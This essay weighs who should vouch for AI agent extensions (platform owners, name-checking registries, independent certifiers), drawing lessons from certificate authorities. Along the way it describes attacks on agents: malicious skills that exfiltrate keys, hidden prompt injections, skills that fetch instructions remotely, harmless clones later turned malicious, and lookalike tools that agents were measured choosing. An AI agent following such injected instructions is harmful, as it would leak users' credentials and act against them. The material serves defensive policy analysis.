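# Who should vouch for AI agent extensions: lessons from certificate authorities

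## What agent extensions are, and how certificate authorities vouch for websites

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, running commands, editing files, calling other software or sending messages. Extensions, often written by strangers, give agents new abilities, and a user can install one with a single command.

Anyone who installs an agent extension has to decide whether to trust code and instructions from a stranger. Browsers face a similar decision whenever they open a website. Since the 1990s they have relied on certificate authorities (CAs), organizations that check who controls a domain name and sign a certificate confirming it. There are several proposals for handling trust in agent extensions. The owner of an agent platform could approve extensions, a registry could check only publishers' names, independent certifiers could inspect the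 extensions, or users could install them without anyone's approval. CAs have done similar work for about thirty years and their failures are on public record, so their history is a reasonable test of these proposals.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

An agent extension is anything a third party supplies that adds abilities to an agent. The most common kind is the skill. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which teaches an agent one task or field, and any scripts and reference material the task needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the format in December 2025 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in October 2026. By then publishers had released 1 million skills, users had installed skills nearly 280 million times, and more than 70 agent platforms supported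 the format. Jones explains in *Agent Skills* that skills are appealing because an agent may know how to do a job without knowing a particular team's process or what that team counts as a good result.

A skill works mostly through plain language. According to NVIDIA's *What Are Agent Skills?*, the file opens with a description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by step-by-step instructions. When the user sets a task, the agent compares it with its skills' descriptions, picks a skill that fits and follows the steps. It usually does this without asking, so the user may not know which stranger's instructions the agent is following.

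An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, another open standard that came from Anthropic. An agent reads a skill, but it calls an MCP server, much as one program calls another. JFrog, which sells tools for securing software, notes in its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) that these servers can give an agent access to databases, online services and the user's own machine. The company found more than 20 critical flaws in MCP servers during 2025, each of which could have let an attacker run code remotely. These flaws were mistakes by honest developers, so an extension can do harm even if nobody intended it to.

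"Plugin" is the loosest of the three words. Makers of agent software mostly use it for a package that adds features to one particular client, the software that installs and runs extensions. Companies tend to encounter all three kinds together. *JFrog launches local AI security for developer laptops* (Sugue, 2026) reports that JFrog now sells a product that searches developers' laptops for skills, plugins and MCP servers that the security team didn't know about.

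What an extension can do depends on what the agent can do. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, which SC Media describes as an open-source agent that people use as a personal and professional assistant, with a marketplace for skills called ClawHub. Snyk (2026), a security company, lists what an OpenClaw skill inherits on installation:

- the ability to run any command on the machine
- permission to read and change files
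- passwords and access keys in configuration files
- the power to send messages by email, Slack or WhatsApp
- a memory that lasts from one session to the next

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that nothing separates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the user is already logged in to. OpenClaw is a permissive example. Some clients ask the user before each command or limit what the agent can access, though asking does little to protect a user who is used to clicking "allow".

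An attack can take little effort. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes a skill named rankaj that posed as a weather tool. It read the file in which the agent kept its access keys and sent the contents to an outside web address. The agent already had permission to read the file, so the skill did not have to break into anything.

### Why users want someone to vouch

In February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. Snyk found that ClawHub required no signature and no security review. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that when Anthropic handed the format to the Linux Foundation in October, the specification still had no version number and security guidelines were only a proposal.

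Security researchers advise users to read every skill before installing it, but this takes time and expertise, and attackers plan for users who lack them. Two of the skills that Koi examined contained a working search tool for the prediction market Polymarket, but code at around line 180 gave an outsider control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. Few people who install a search tool are likely to read that far. The growing number of skills also makes them harder to review. Snyk saw new skills rise from under 50 a day in mid-January 2026 to over 500 a day by early February.

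It makes sense, then, for someone competent to check once on behalf of many. An attestor does this check and tells others that an extension, or its publisher, meets a stated condition. An attestation is the attestor's signed statement, tied to one publisher or one exact release. The relying party is whoever acts on that statement without having made or paid for it, usually the user and the client.

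How large is the problem? Four security companies produced figures in the first half of 2026, and they differ a good deal.

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) reports Snyk's scan of 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub. The scanner, which combined fixed rules with language models acting as judges, found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%). Critical problems were malicious code, suspicious downloads and prompt injections, which are text written to hijack the agent that reads it. The researchers then reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, about 1.9% of the total. They consider this an undercount because attackers kept uploading after the data was collected. A much larger number from the same scan also circulates because the headline of Snyk's announcement refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads".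 According to the announcement's text, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity, down to an access key carelessly left in the file.

Koi's audit came out at almost the same time, and *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) covered it on 3 February. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding himself. He counted 341 malicious skills, about 12%. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign and used nearly the same trick, which was professional-looking documentation with instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was really a program for stealing passwords. Two weeks later Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown past 10,700 skills, so the share was below 8% even if all 824 were still there.

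JFrog reported the highest count, 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh. It scanned the skills in early 2026 and published the figure in May. JFrog says it filtered out many false positives, but it only outlines its method and doesn't give the total number of skills scanned, so readers can't calculate a rate. The highest rate comes from the antivirus company Bitdefender, which, according to Unit 42, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks.

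Averaging these figures would be misleading because they come from different weeks, cover different sets of skills and use different definitions of what counts.

 

All four companies also sell protection against the malicious skills they were counting, which gives them an incentive to report high figures. Still, even the lowest figure, which was confirmed by hand and is an admitted undercount, means that roughly one skill in fifty was an attack. Many of these skills came from the same attackers. One campaign accounts for nearly all the malicious skills in Koi's first audit, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues traced more than 40 skills to a single party that generated them with a program.

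### How a browser decides to trust a website

Suppose a bank wants customers to reach it safely at its own domain name. The steps run as follows.

1. The bank generates a key pair: a private key, which stays on its server, and a public key, which it can show to anyone. The private key produces signatures that anyone can check with the public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
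2. The bank sends its public key and domain name to a CA and proves that it controls the domain. Typically the CA issues a random value, and the bank places it in a file at a set address on its site, or in the domain's entry in the internet's directory of names. The CA then looks for the value there. Software can handle the whole exchange.
3. The CA writes a certificate containing the domain name, the public key and an expiry date, and signs it with a private key of its own.
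4. The CA does not normally use its most valuable key for this. It keeps a root key under heavy guard and uses it to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, which in turn signs the certificates of websites. The result is a chain from the bank's certificate to the root.
5. When a customer connects, the bank's server sends its certificate and the intermediate one. It also signs data that is unique to this connection, which proves that it holds the private key and has not merely copied somebody's certificate.
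6. The browser checks the name, the dates and each signature up the chain. If the chain ends at a root certificate in the browser's root store, its list of accepted CAs, the connection goes ahead. Otherwise the customer sees a warning.

The cryptography does not determine who belongs in the root store. On his blog Unmitigated Risk, the security practitioner Ryan Hurst distinguishes the chain of signatures from a hierarchy of accountability, which explains why browsers accept a CA and when they stop accepting it. Most of the field's vocabulary concerns this hierarchy.

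A root programme is the team and set of rules that determine which CAs enter and leave a root store. Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run one, and Google runs one for Chrome. The *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA to follow the Baseline Requirements, a common rulebook from a forum of CAs and browser makers, and adds further requirements.

One of these is the audit, in which an outside assessor checks that a CA follows its published policy. Google wants a full audit at least every 365 days, with no gaps, from when a root key is created until it is destroyed or removed from the store. Unmitigated Risk points out that the assessors are usually accountants and examine a sample of evidence from the CA that pays them.

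Misissuance occurs when a CA signs a certificate that the rules do not allow, such as one for a domain whose owner never asked for it. CAs in Chrome's root store must publicly report every misissuance, however minor it seems. The usual remedy is to revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires. CAs also revoke certificates when a thief has copied a site's private key, but revocation protects only browsers that receive notice of it.

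Certificate Transparency (CT) logs are public lists of certificates from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed, so a domain's owner can search them for certificates that should not exist. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome has required CAs to log a preliminary version of each certificate before issuing the real one. Distrust is a root programme's decision to stop accepting a CA. Google can remove the CA's root from the store, or set a cut-off date after which Chrome rejects the CA's new certificates but still accepts older ones until they expire.

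CAs also vouch for software publishers. A code-signing certificate lets a publisher sign programs under a name that the CA has checked, and an operating system can check the signature before it runs the program. Since extensions are software, code signing is in some ways a closer comparison than website certificates. But it helps only where a signature is required. The Mac malware that Koi analyzed was not signed with a developer certificate, and the attackers simply told users to paste the installation command into a terminal.

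### Where the comparison fits and where it is loose

| On the web | Among agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Website operator | Publisher | A publisher usually hands over a copy that runs on the user's machine |
| Domain name | Publisher's name | A domain name is unique worldwide; an account name may be unique only within one registry |
| CA | Attestor | A CA checks control of a name; an attestor may also judge behaviour |
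| Certificate | Attestation | A certificate covers a name and a key; an attestation may cover one exact release |
| Browser | Client | A browser confines web pages; a client may give an extension all the agent's permissions |
| Root store and root programme | A client's list of accepted attestors, and whoever keeps it | A few browser makers set the terms on the web; more than 70 platforms run skills |
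| No close equivalent | Registry, such as ClawHub | Websites reach the browser without passing through a shop |

The two kinds of statement differ most in what they cover. A certificate for a payments site shows that whoever controls the domain is at the other end of the connection and, in the words of Unmitigated Risk, "nothing more". A swindler who registers a domain can get a valid certificate for it. This is tolerable on the web partly because a page runs inside the browser and ordinarily cannot read the visitor's files. People who install a skill let it act with their agent's powers, and they want to know how it will behave.

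NVIDIA says that verification of its own skills lets a developer confirm that a skill is authentic, unmodified since publication and safe to run. Signatures can establish the first two, but deciding whether a skill is safe requires a judgement about its behaviour, which a website's CA never has to make.

Judging a skill's behaviour is also much harder than checking who controls a domain, which a machine can do with a yes-or-no test that anyone can repeat. A skill's behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions, the model that reads them and whatever else is in the agent's context, and scanners both miss harmful skills and flag harmless ones. Checking names instead does not fully solve the problem. Koi found 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own, including "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". An attestor could truthfully confirm that the publisher of "clawhubb" controlled that name, even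 though the name was an imitation.

A bank can rewrite its website every day under the same certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover the content. An attestation about an extension's behaviour, however, is out of date as soon as that behaviour changes. About 2.9% of the ClawHub skills in the scan by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues relied on outside addresses that could control what the agent did at run time. One skill downloaded its instructions afresh on every run, so its operator could redirect every user's agent without publishing a new version. An attestor who had checked every file in the original folder would not have seen the instructions downloaded later.

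Attackers have used ordinary updates for the same purpose. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs uncovered on skills.sh in the summer of 2026. The attackers copied existing skills, left the copies harmless while installations built up, then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installations, though this is not a count of people. Vercel, which runs the registry, and Microsoft took down the skills that Zenity had identified, but installed copies stayed on users' machines until the users deleted them.

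## The case for the agent platform's owner

The platform's owner is the company behind the agent or its marketplace. A large part of the case for letting it vouch for extensions is that a company that makes the agent can do more about a harmful extension than a registry such as skills.sh can. The company's software installs and runs the extensions, and could switch off copies that users already have.

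With one company in charge, users know whom to hold responsible. The owner also has information that an outside inspector lacks. Anthropic tracks the health and usage of the servers in its directory, and OpenAI reviews user reports of harmful or misleading plugins, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. The owner could also lose customers, since someone whose passwords leak through a plugin may well give up the agent too. These are reasons to expect careful checking, but some companies have done far more of it than others.

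### How NVIDIA verifies its skills

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* documents the company's process step by step, which makes NVIDIA a useful example, though it isn't a typical platform owner. Its catalogue holds skills for using NVIDIA's own software, such as the route planner cuOpt, and NVIDIA designs them to run on other companies' agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

1. A scanner called SkillSpector reads the skill. It looks for ordinary software risks, such as scripts that collect passwords, and for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions or a mismatch between the skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. The skill's developers must fix high-risk findings or record why they accept them.
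2. Another program compares the skill with those already in the catalogue, so that the same ability doesn't appear twice under different names.
3. Agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill. NVIDIA scores both attempts on qualities such as correctness, security and efficiency, and publishes the difference. A skill that doesn't improve the agent's work isn't ready for release, even if the scan found nothing wrong.
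4. The author fills in a skill card, which states the skill's owner, licence, intended use and known risks. A reviewer checks it.
5. NVIDIA signs the skill. The signature sits in a file of its own and covers everything else in the folder, including scripts and reference material.
6. Before installing the skill, the user downloads NVIDIA's root certificate and runs a checking program on the folder. The check fails if anyone has changed a file since NVIDIA signed it. In strict mode it also fails if anyone has added one.

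NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." Any assurance of safety has to come from the scan and the evaluation, and scanners miss things.

SkillSpector also skips what NVIDIA calls the artifact and evaluation trees, although the signature covers the whole directory. A released skill can include its evaluation tasks, so a user may receive signed files that SkillSpector never scanned.

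The root certificate is NVIDIA's own, so no equivalent of a browser's root programme could distrust it on users' behalf. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from the GitHub repository that holds the skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace both the certificate and the skills, and a first-time user's check would still succeed. Only someone who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would see the check fail.

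A browser checks certificates automatically on every visit, whereas NVIDIA asks users or their build systems to run a command. The example command in NVIDIA's announcement of the programme ignores unsigned files, so it would accept a folder to which somebody had added a script. The documentation recommends the strict check instead. NVIDIA described its signing as an experiment in the same announcement, and some of these gaps are easy to close.

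### Docker's catalogue

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, reviews MCP servers written by others. Docker (2025) says it ties each server it builds to one commit, an exact revision of the source code identified by a fingerprint of its contents. The fingerprint always refers to the same code, so the result of a review remains attached to what the reviewer read, even though a label such as "latest" may later point to different code.

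Every night a program looks for new code from the servers' developers and proposes updates. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read the changes and grade the risk. A critical finding blocks the update. People make the final judgement, though Docker hopes to eventually approve most updates automatically. Text hidden in the code could hijack an AI reviewer, so Docker gives the reviewers no internet access, no passwords and no ability to change the code.

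Docker introduced these reviews partly because ordinary scanners can overlook harmful behaviour in technically sound code. Its example is postmark-mcp, a package that impersonated a real product, with one added line that sent a copy of every outgoing email to an attacker. By December 2025 Docker's reviews had found mistakes with security implications but nothing malicious.

Docker's badge shows only whether a server comes from a "known publisher" or from the community. Docker reviews the code in both cases, so the badge is not a safety rating.

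Commit pinning works only for code that Docker can copy and build. Many MCP servers run on their developers' own machines, where the developers can change the program at any time. This is the main difficulty for Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories.

### The Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft directories

Anthropic lists remote MCP servers as "connectors" and has a separate process for plugins. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* covers submissions to a directory that ChatGPT and Codex share, where plugins can contain skills, an MCP server or both. Microsoft's store is less comparable because it lists whole agents as well as add-ins. It has three tiers, the lowest of which appears in *Know about app compliance program for security, data handling, and privacy*.

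| Listing | What the check covers | Who checks | What the badge or listing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic connector, Community | Compliance with directory policy | Software | Anthropic has screened it but hasn't reviewed it in depth |
| Anthropic connector, Verified | Policy, plus a working test of each tool | Software, then Anthropic's reviewers | It met the policy at the time of review |
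| Anthropic plugin | Structure and security of each version | Software, with reviewers for doubtful versions | "Anthropic Verified" means additional quality and safety review |
| OpenAI plugin | Publisher's identity, skills, tool descriptions and test cases | Software and OpenAI's review team | The listing shows the publisher's verified name |
| Microsoft publisher verification | Developer's identity | Microsoft, through its partner accounts | The developer is who it says it is |
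| Microsoft Publisher Attestation | Whether a questionnaire is complete and consistent | Microsoft's analysts | The developer has described its own practices |
| Microsoft 365 Certification | Security controls and data handling, with yearly penetration tests | Independent auditors | The app has passed the audit |

Anthropic now promises less with its Verified label. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* said that the company had reviewed connectors with the label "for quality and security". By November, Anthropic said it had tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and added that verification "isn't a security audit". An owner that wants to protect its customers also has a reason to promise them little. Developers can't apply for the label. An automatic process picks connectors that are highly useful to Claude users, so reviewers spend their time on those, which may not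 be the riskiest.

Some of the checks directly affect security. Claude can run a tool marked as read-only without asking the user, but it always asks before running one marked as destructive. Developers write these labels themselves, so a false label could let a destructive tool run without the user's approval. Anthropic's directory policy also bans hidden instructions and any software that tells Claude to fetch its instructions from elsewhere, a technique that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found on ClawHub.

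Plugins get more exact approval than connectors. Anthropic scans each new commit, and by default a reviewer publishes each version that passes. For some plugins, later versions go live automatically after passing the scan. If an update fails the security scan, later versions must wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. A connector's developer, by contrast, can change its tools the day after Anthropic verifies them.

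OpenAI puts more weight on identity. A publisher must verify a personal or business name, and anyone submitting an MCP server must place a token at a set address on its domain, much as a website owner does for a CA. Anthropic's directory doesn't require this proof. OpenAI also asks for five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid publishers from suggesting that OpenAI made or endorses their plugins.

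After publication, OpenAI scans each hosted server daily. If a developer changes a tool's description, the old one stays in use until the new one passes the checks. But OpenAI keeps only the description, not the program behind it. If a developer changes what a tool does without changing its description, OpenAI's comparison of descriptions would miss the change, though users might notice and report it.

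Microsoft's middle tier, Publisher Attestation, offers less assurance than its name suggests, because the developer makes the statement, not Microsoft. The questionnaire covers more than 80 factors, yet most developers can finish it within an hour. Microsoft warns that it "does not independently verify" the answers, though its analysts look for inconsistencies and faults such as broken links. The approval lasts a year, and Microsoft may revoke it if the answers prove false or the app has a security failure. Certification is far more demanding, and Microsoft has brought in outside auditors for it. The Microsoft 365 admin center shows a customer's administrator any certification or attestation information available for an agent, and the administrator decides whether to deploy or block the agent. Users can then find the allowed agents in Microsoft's Agent Store.

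### DeepSeek's planned store

The Chinese company DeepSeek let a large plugin market develop around Harness, its agent software, before it had an official store. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) counts about 35,000 third-party plugins in early November. Roughly 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. Two months earlier, Leiphone's *我们拆了 1.1 万个 DeepSeek Harness 插件，发现官方几乎没有建立插件治理机制* had examined 11,000 of these plugins and concluded that DeepSeek had almost no system for governing them. It warned that an installed plugin could read the user's access key.

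DeepSeek now plans an official marketplace, with token incentives for developers and a more secure plugin interface. The plans TechNode reported in November 2026 included no rules on who would review plugins or what they would check. The marketplace would make plugins easier to find, and users might assume that DeepSeek had approved them. The case for platform owners assumes that they will check extensions for fear of losing customers, but DeepSeek's product had 1.54 million daily users before the company had announced any such checks.

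### Objections and replies

An obvious criticism of NVIDIA's programme is that the company vouches for its own products. It writes the skills, scans them, scores them and issues the certificate. NVIDIA answers that each stage leaves evidence, such as a scan report or a benchmark, so a reviewer needn't take the author's word. This helps, although NVIDIA produces the evidence too. The criticism applies mainly to the claims about safety and usefulness, because NVIDIA has products to promote. It hardly applies to the signature, since nobody is better placed than NVIDIA to say whether it released a file.

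Rivals have a different worry, which is that the owner could use its rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI says that plugins should do something its own products don't, which could exclude a plugin that does the same job better. It also lets plugins sell physical goods but not digital ones, including subscriptions. In its general marketplace policies, Microsoft (2024) discourages products that duplicate others in "well-served areas" and bars publishers from mentioning in a listing that a product is available on other cloud marketplaces. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to remove an extension at any time and for any reason.

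These rules aren't necessarily aimed at competitors, since a directory full of near-identical plugins would be hard to use, but they give the owner a lot of discretion. Anthropic replies that listing is free, that everyone goes through one review process, and that it doesn't recommend one connector over another. Search ranking depends on usage. Still, Anthropic decides which connectors receive the closer review, and some features work only for Verified ones. Developers can appeal a refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI, but the same company decides the appeal.

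A better reply for Anthropic is that anyone who knows an unlisted connector's address can add it without the directory, so a developer who is left out loses visibility and a badge but can still reach users. But this weakens the safety case, because nobody at Anthropic has reviewed these connectors. As a partial remedy, Anthropic offers organizations an optional scan of the skills and plugins their members upload, though users can still use a doubtful item after acknowledging a warning.

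A platform owner's approval also covers only that platform's users. OpenAI tells developers who have been through Anthropic's process that "Claude marketplace listings and approvals don't transfer", so they need a second review. More than 70 platforms run skills, so few developers could go through review on all of them, and the smaller platforms may not have the staff to review anything.

NVIDIA avoids this problem by using open formats for its skills and signatures, so users can check a signature in any agent. But it gives up the platform owner's main advantage. It doesn't run Claude Code or Codex, so it can't switch off a bad skill there, and it relies on those products' makers or users to check the signature.

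## The case for open registries that check only the publisher's name

NVIDIA's signature is most useful for checking whether NVIDIA released a file. A central registry could provide that check for every publisher and let others judge whether an extension is useful or safe. Software can check names at almost no cost, so the registry can admit a student with one small tool on the same terms as Microsoft. Its operators also have less room to favour particular publishers, because they check only who controls a name and not what the product does. A platform owner, by contrast, can reject a plugin because it resembles one of the owner's products. A shared registry would also give each publisher one name that every platform recognizes.

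The official registry for MCP servers follows this plan. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. At the end of November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project still called the registry a preview and warned that it might reset the data.

### How the MCP Registry works

Before listing a server, a publisher must prove control of a name in one of three ways. The method determines the format of the server's name.

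| Proof | What the publisher does | Name for a weather server |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Logs in to GitHub and enters a code | io.github.alice/weather, for the user alice |
| DNS | Creates a key pair and puts the public key in the domain's entry in the internet's directory of names | com.example/weather, for the owner of example.com |
| HTTP | Puts the public key in a file at a set address on the domain's website | com.example/weather |

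For the DNS and HTTP proofs, the publisher's software signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key it finds at the domain. A CA does something similar when it looks for a random value. But the registry tries every valid key in the directory entry, so if a publisher leaves an old key there, anyone with a copy of the matching private key can still pass the check.

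Even a check this simple requires deciding who may act for an organization. The registry once let any member of a GitHub organization publish under the organization's name, which meant that a junior member could overwrite its servers. Now only owners can publish. This has made publishing more awkward, because the registry can't identify owners from the ordinary GitHub login. Organizations have to use an access token or GitHub's automated build service instead.

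The registry stores a short file about the server but not the server's code. The file contains the server's name, a description, the settings needed to run it and a pointer to it. The pointer may lead to a package on npm, a large public store of JavaScript code, or to a server running on the publisher's own machines.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* states that users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security vulnerabilities, so the flaws that JFrog found in honest developers' servers would not be grounds for removal. The maintainers still have to judge what counts as malware or spam.

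The registry leaves most of the judging to other organizations. It relies on package stores such as npm to scan code, and on downstream catalogues to add ratings, reviews and further security checks. These catalogues copy the registry's data, perhaps once an hour, and agent software should read from them rather than from the registry. This lets a bank use a strict catalogue and a hobbyist use a loose one, both built on the same verified names. But a catalogue doesn't have to check anything. Its operators might assume that npm has scanned the code, and if a server runs on the publisher's own machines, there may be no package for npm to scan.

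### What domain-validated certificates did for the web

CAs do a similarly narrow check when they issue a domain-validated certificate, confirming only that the applicant controls the domain. They sold these certificates for years before Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, began issuing them free and automatically in the mid-2010s. Small sites that would never have paid for a certificate could then encrypt their traffic. Within a few years most page loads were encrypted, partly because of free certificates and partly because browsers had begun to warn visitors about unencrypted pages.

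Swindlers could get certificates just as easily. Expedited Security's *Domain validated HTTPS certs* (2021) describes two certificates from November 2015 for domains that looked like Google's but belonged to somebody else. Someone used one of the domains for fraud. The company argues that the certificates weren't fake, because domain validation offers only "encryption for whoever runs a domain". Let's Encrypt similarly argued that a CA sees a domain name and not what the site does with it, and that browsers' lists of dangerous sites are a better defence against phishing.

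Many visitors didn't know this and took the padlock in the address bar as a sign that a site was honest. Google eventually replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon. A "verified" badge beside an extension's name could mislead people in the same way.

I think the bargain was a good one for the web, but it doesn't carry over fully to agents.

A verified publisher's name helps only if the user already knows which publisher they want, or their client is configured with that publisher's name. Encryption, by contrast, keeps out eavesdroppers even when the visitor knows nothing about the site's owner.

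### Cloned skills under lookalike names

The attack on skills.sh in the summer of 2026 shows how little a name check does for users who don't know the right name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it day by day. The target was Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose developers publish on GitHub as paperclipai. On 2 July an attacker created an organization called getpaperclipai, registered a matching web domain and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were all still harmless, and one already showed 2,264 installations.

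On 11 July the attacker hid the password-stealing instructions in a new installation guide. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. That day the family of skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list.

The attacker owned getpaperclipai and the matching domain, so all three of the MCP Registry's proofs would have succeeded. They would have succeeded again on 11 July, because the owner was the same even though the skills had changed.

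The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public store of Python code. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. This partly supports leaving security to others, since many people look for malware on PyPI. But the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious, while the trending list promoted them to new users.

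Names that are easy to register help attackers too. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names, apparently reserved for future attacks.

### Agents that choose the wrong provider

A user may know which publisher to trust and still get another publisher's tool, because the agent chooses which tool to call. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how often this happens. They connected an agent to two MCP servers. The legitimate one offered a tool called data_fetch_and_store, which fetched a dataset and saved it. The other belonged to an attacker, who could not tamper with the legitimate server and could only choose how to present a rival tool.

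The researchers varied three things about the rival tool:

- its name, which was either unrelated or identical to the real one
- its description, which was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to add claims such as official approval
- its inputs, which either matched those of the real tool or didn't

This gave twelve combinations. For each, they gave five models ten differently worded requests, repeating each request five times, for 50 trials per model. The table shows four of the twelve. The first figure is how often the model chose the attacker's tool, and the figure in brackets is how often it asked the user for clarification instead.

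| What the attacker's tool had in common with the real one | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (20%) | 2% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Name and description | 0% (22%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (46%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Name, description and inputs | 6% (94%) | 100% (0%) | 84% (16%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Inputs, and a similar description claiming approval | 0% (22%) | 50% (0%) | 42% (56%) | 4% (0%) | 20% (0%) |

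Copying the name alone hardly ever worked. When the attacker copied everything, three of the models chose the wrong tool every time, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user, which is safer but leaves the user to work out which tool is genuine. The last row matters most for a registry, because the attacker's tool had a different name and was still chosen in up to half the trials, so a rule against duplicate names would not have stopped it.

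The experiment covered one task in a test environment, and the user had already connected to the attacker's server, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. It also didn't test a client that enforces verified publisher names. It does show that the result of a check at publication can be lost by the time the agent picks a tool. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a server, so two verified publishers can offer tools with the same name.

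Anbiaee and colleagues want clients to tie each tool to a verified provider, for example through signed lists of tools. That would extend the name check, but the user or the client would still have to specify which provider to use.

### The hijacked country domains

Domain checks also depend on the organizations that run the domain name system. Each country-code ending, such as .gh for Ghana, has a registry that records which servers answer for the domains under it. In late September 2026, attackers compromised the endings of Ghana, Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) explains that the attackers changed these records and then obtained certificates for domains belonging to Google and other organizations. A CA looking for its random value would have found it, because the attackers controlled where the CA looked. Google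 saw no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong.

Fadda (2026), in *Certificati veri per domini falsi*, counts 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains and adds that Google couldn't guarantee it had identified every victim. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* relays a higher total from the news site iTnews. That total includes other organizations' domains, and nobody had independently reproduced it. Most of the certificates in each country were issued within about 90 minutes.

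Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* traces the Google and YouTube certificates through public logs. Let's Encrypt issued nearly all of them. The CAs revoked the .gh certificates on 26 September, four days after issuing them, and finished revoking the others on 1 October. Until their browser blocked the certificates, visitors redirected by the attackers could have reached a fake Google site without a warning.

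The MCP Registry's domain proofs have the same weakness. Someone who controlled Ghana's domain records could have put a new key in the entry for any .gh domain and published servers as its owner. The HTTP proof would not have helped much, because the registry uses the same records to find the website. Names based on GitHub accounts would have been safe from this attack because they don't depend on the publisher's domain. The registry checks ownership at the time of publication, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, so recovering the domain would not by itself remove what the attacker had published.

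Google advises domain owners to publish records that limit which CAs may issue certificates for their domains. This helps against some attacks, but an attacker who controls a domain's records can change the limits too.

### Blocking and tracing

The best reply to these failures is that verified names make an attack easier to stop once somebody notices it. They also prevent the simplest kind of impersonation. The attacker on skills.sh had to use getpaperclipai because paperclipai belonged to someone else, and a careful user could have spotted the difference.

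When Zenity reported the campaign, it named two GitHub organizations, and Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours. Other companies could search their machines for the same two names. A client could also block everything published under a name, including later releases. Without names, defenders would have to recognize each malicious skill by its contents. They still have to do that for copies of the attacker's instructions, which Zenity Labs warns may survive in other people's repositories.

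The MCP Registry is set up to pass such warnings on. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark it as deleted but keep its entry visible, so that catalogues can see the deletion and drop the server too, though the policy doesn't require them to.

Tracing the attacker is harder because a GitHub name leads only to an account, and the account behind these skills showed no public activity before 2 July, three days before the skills appeared on skills.sh. About a week later, the attacker had a second organization that imitated another AI tool. A minimum account age like the one ClawHub had in February would have delayed the first skills by only a few days. OpenAI's check of a personal or business name gives investigators more information, but it also excludes honest developers who want to publish under a pseudonym.

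## The case for independent certifiers

A verified name shows who published an extension but not what the extension does, and a platform owner's approval counts only on its own platform. Independent certifiers are meant to solve both problems. Admitted under common rules, they would examine extensions and sign the results. Any client that accepted a certifier could rely on its signature. This is close to how CAs work on the web, except that certifiers would judge behaviour as well as identity.

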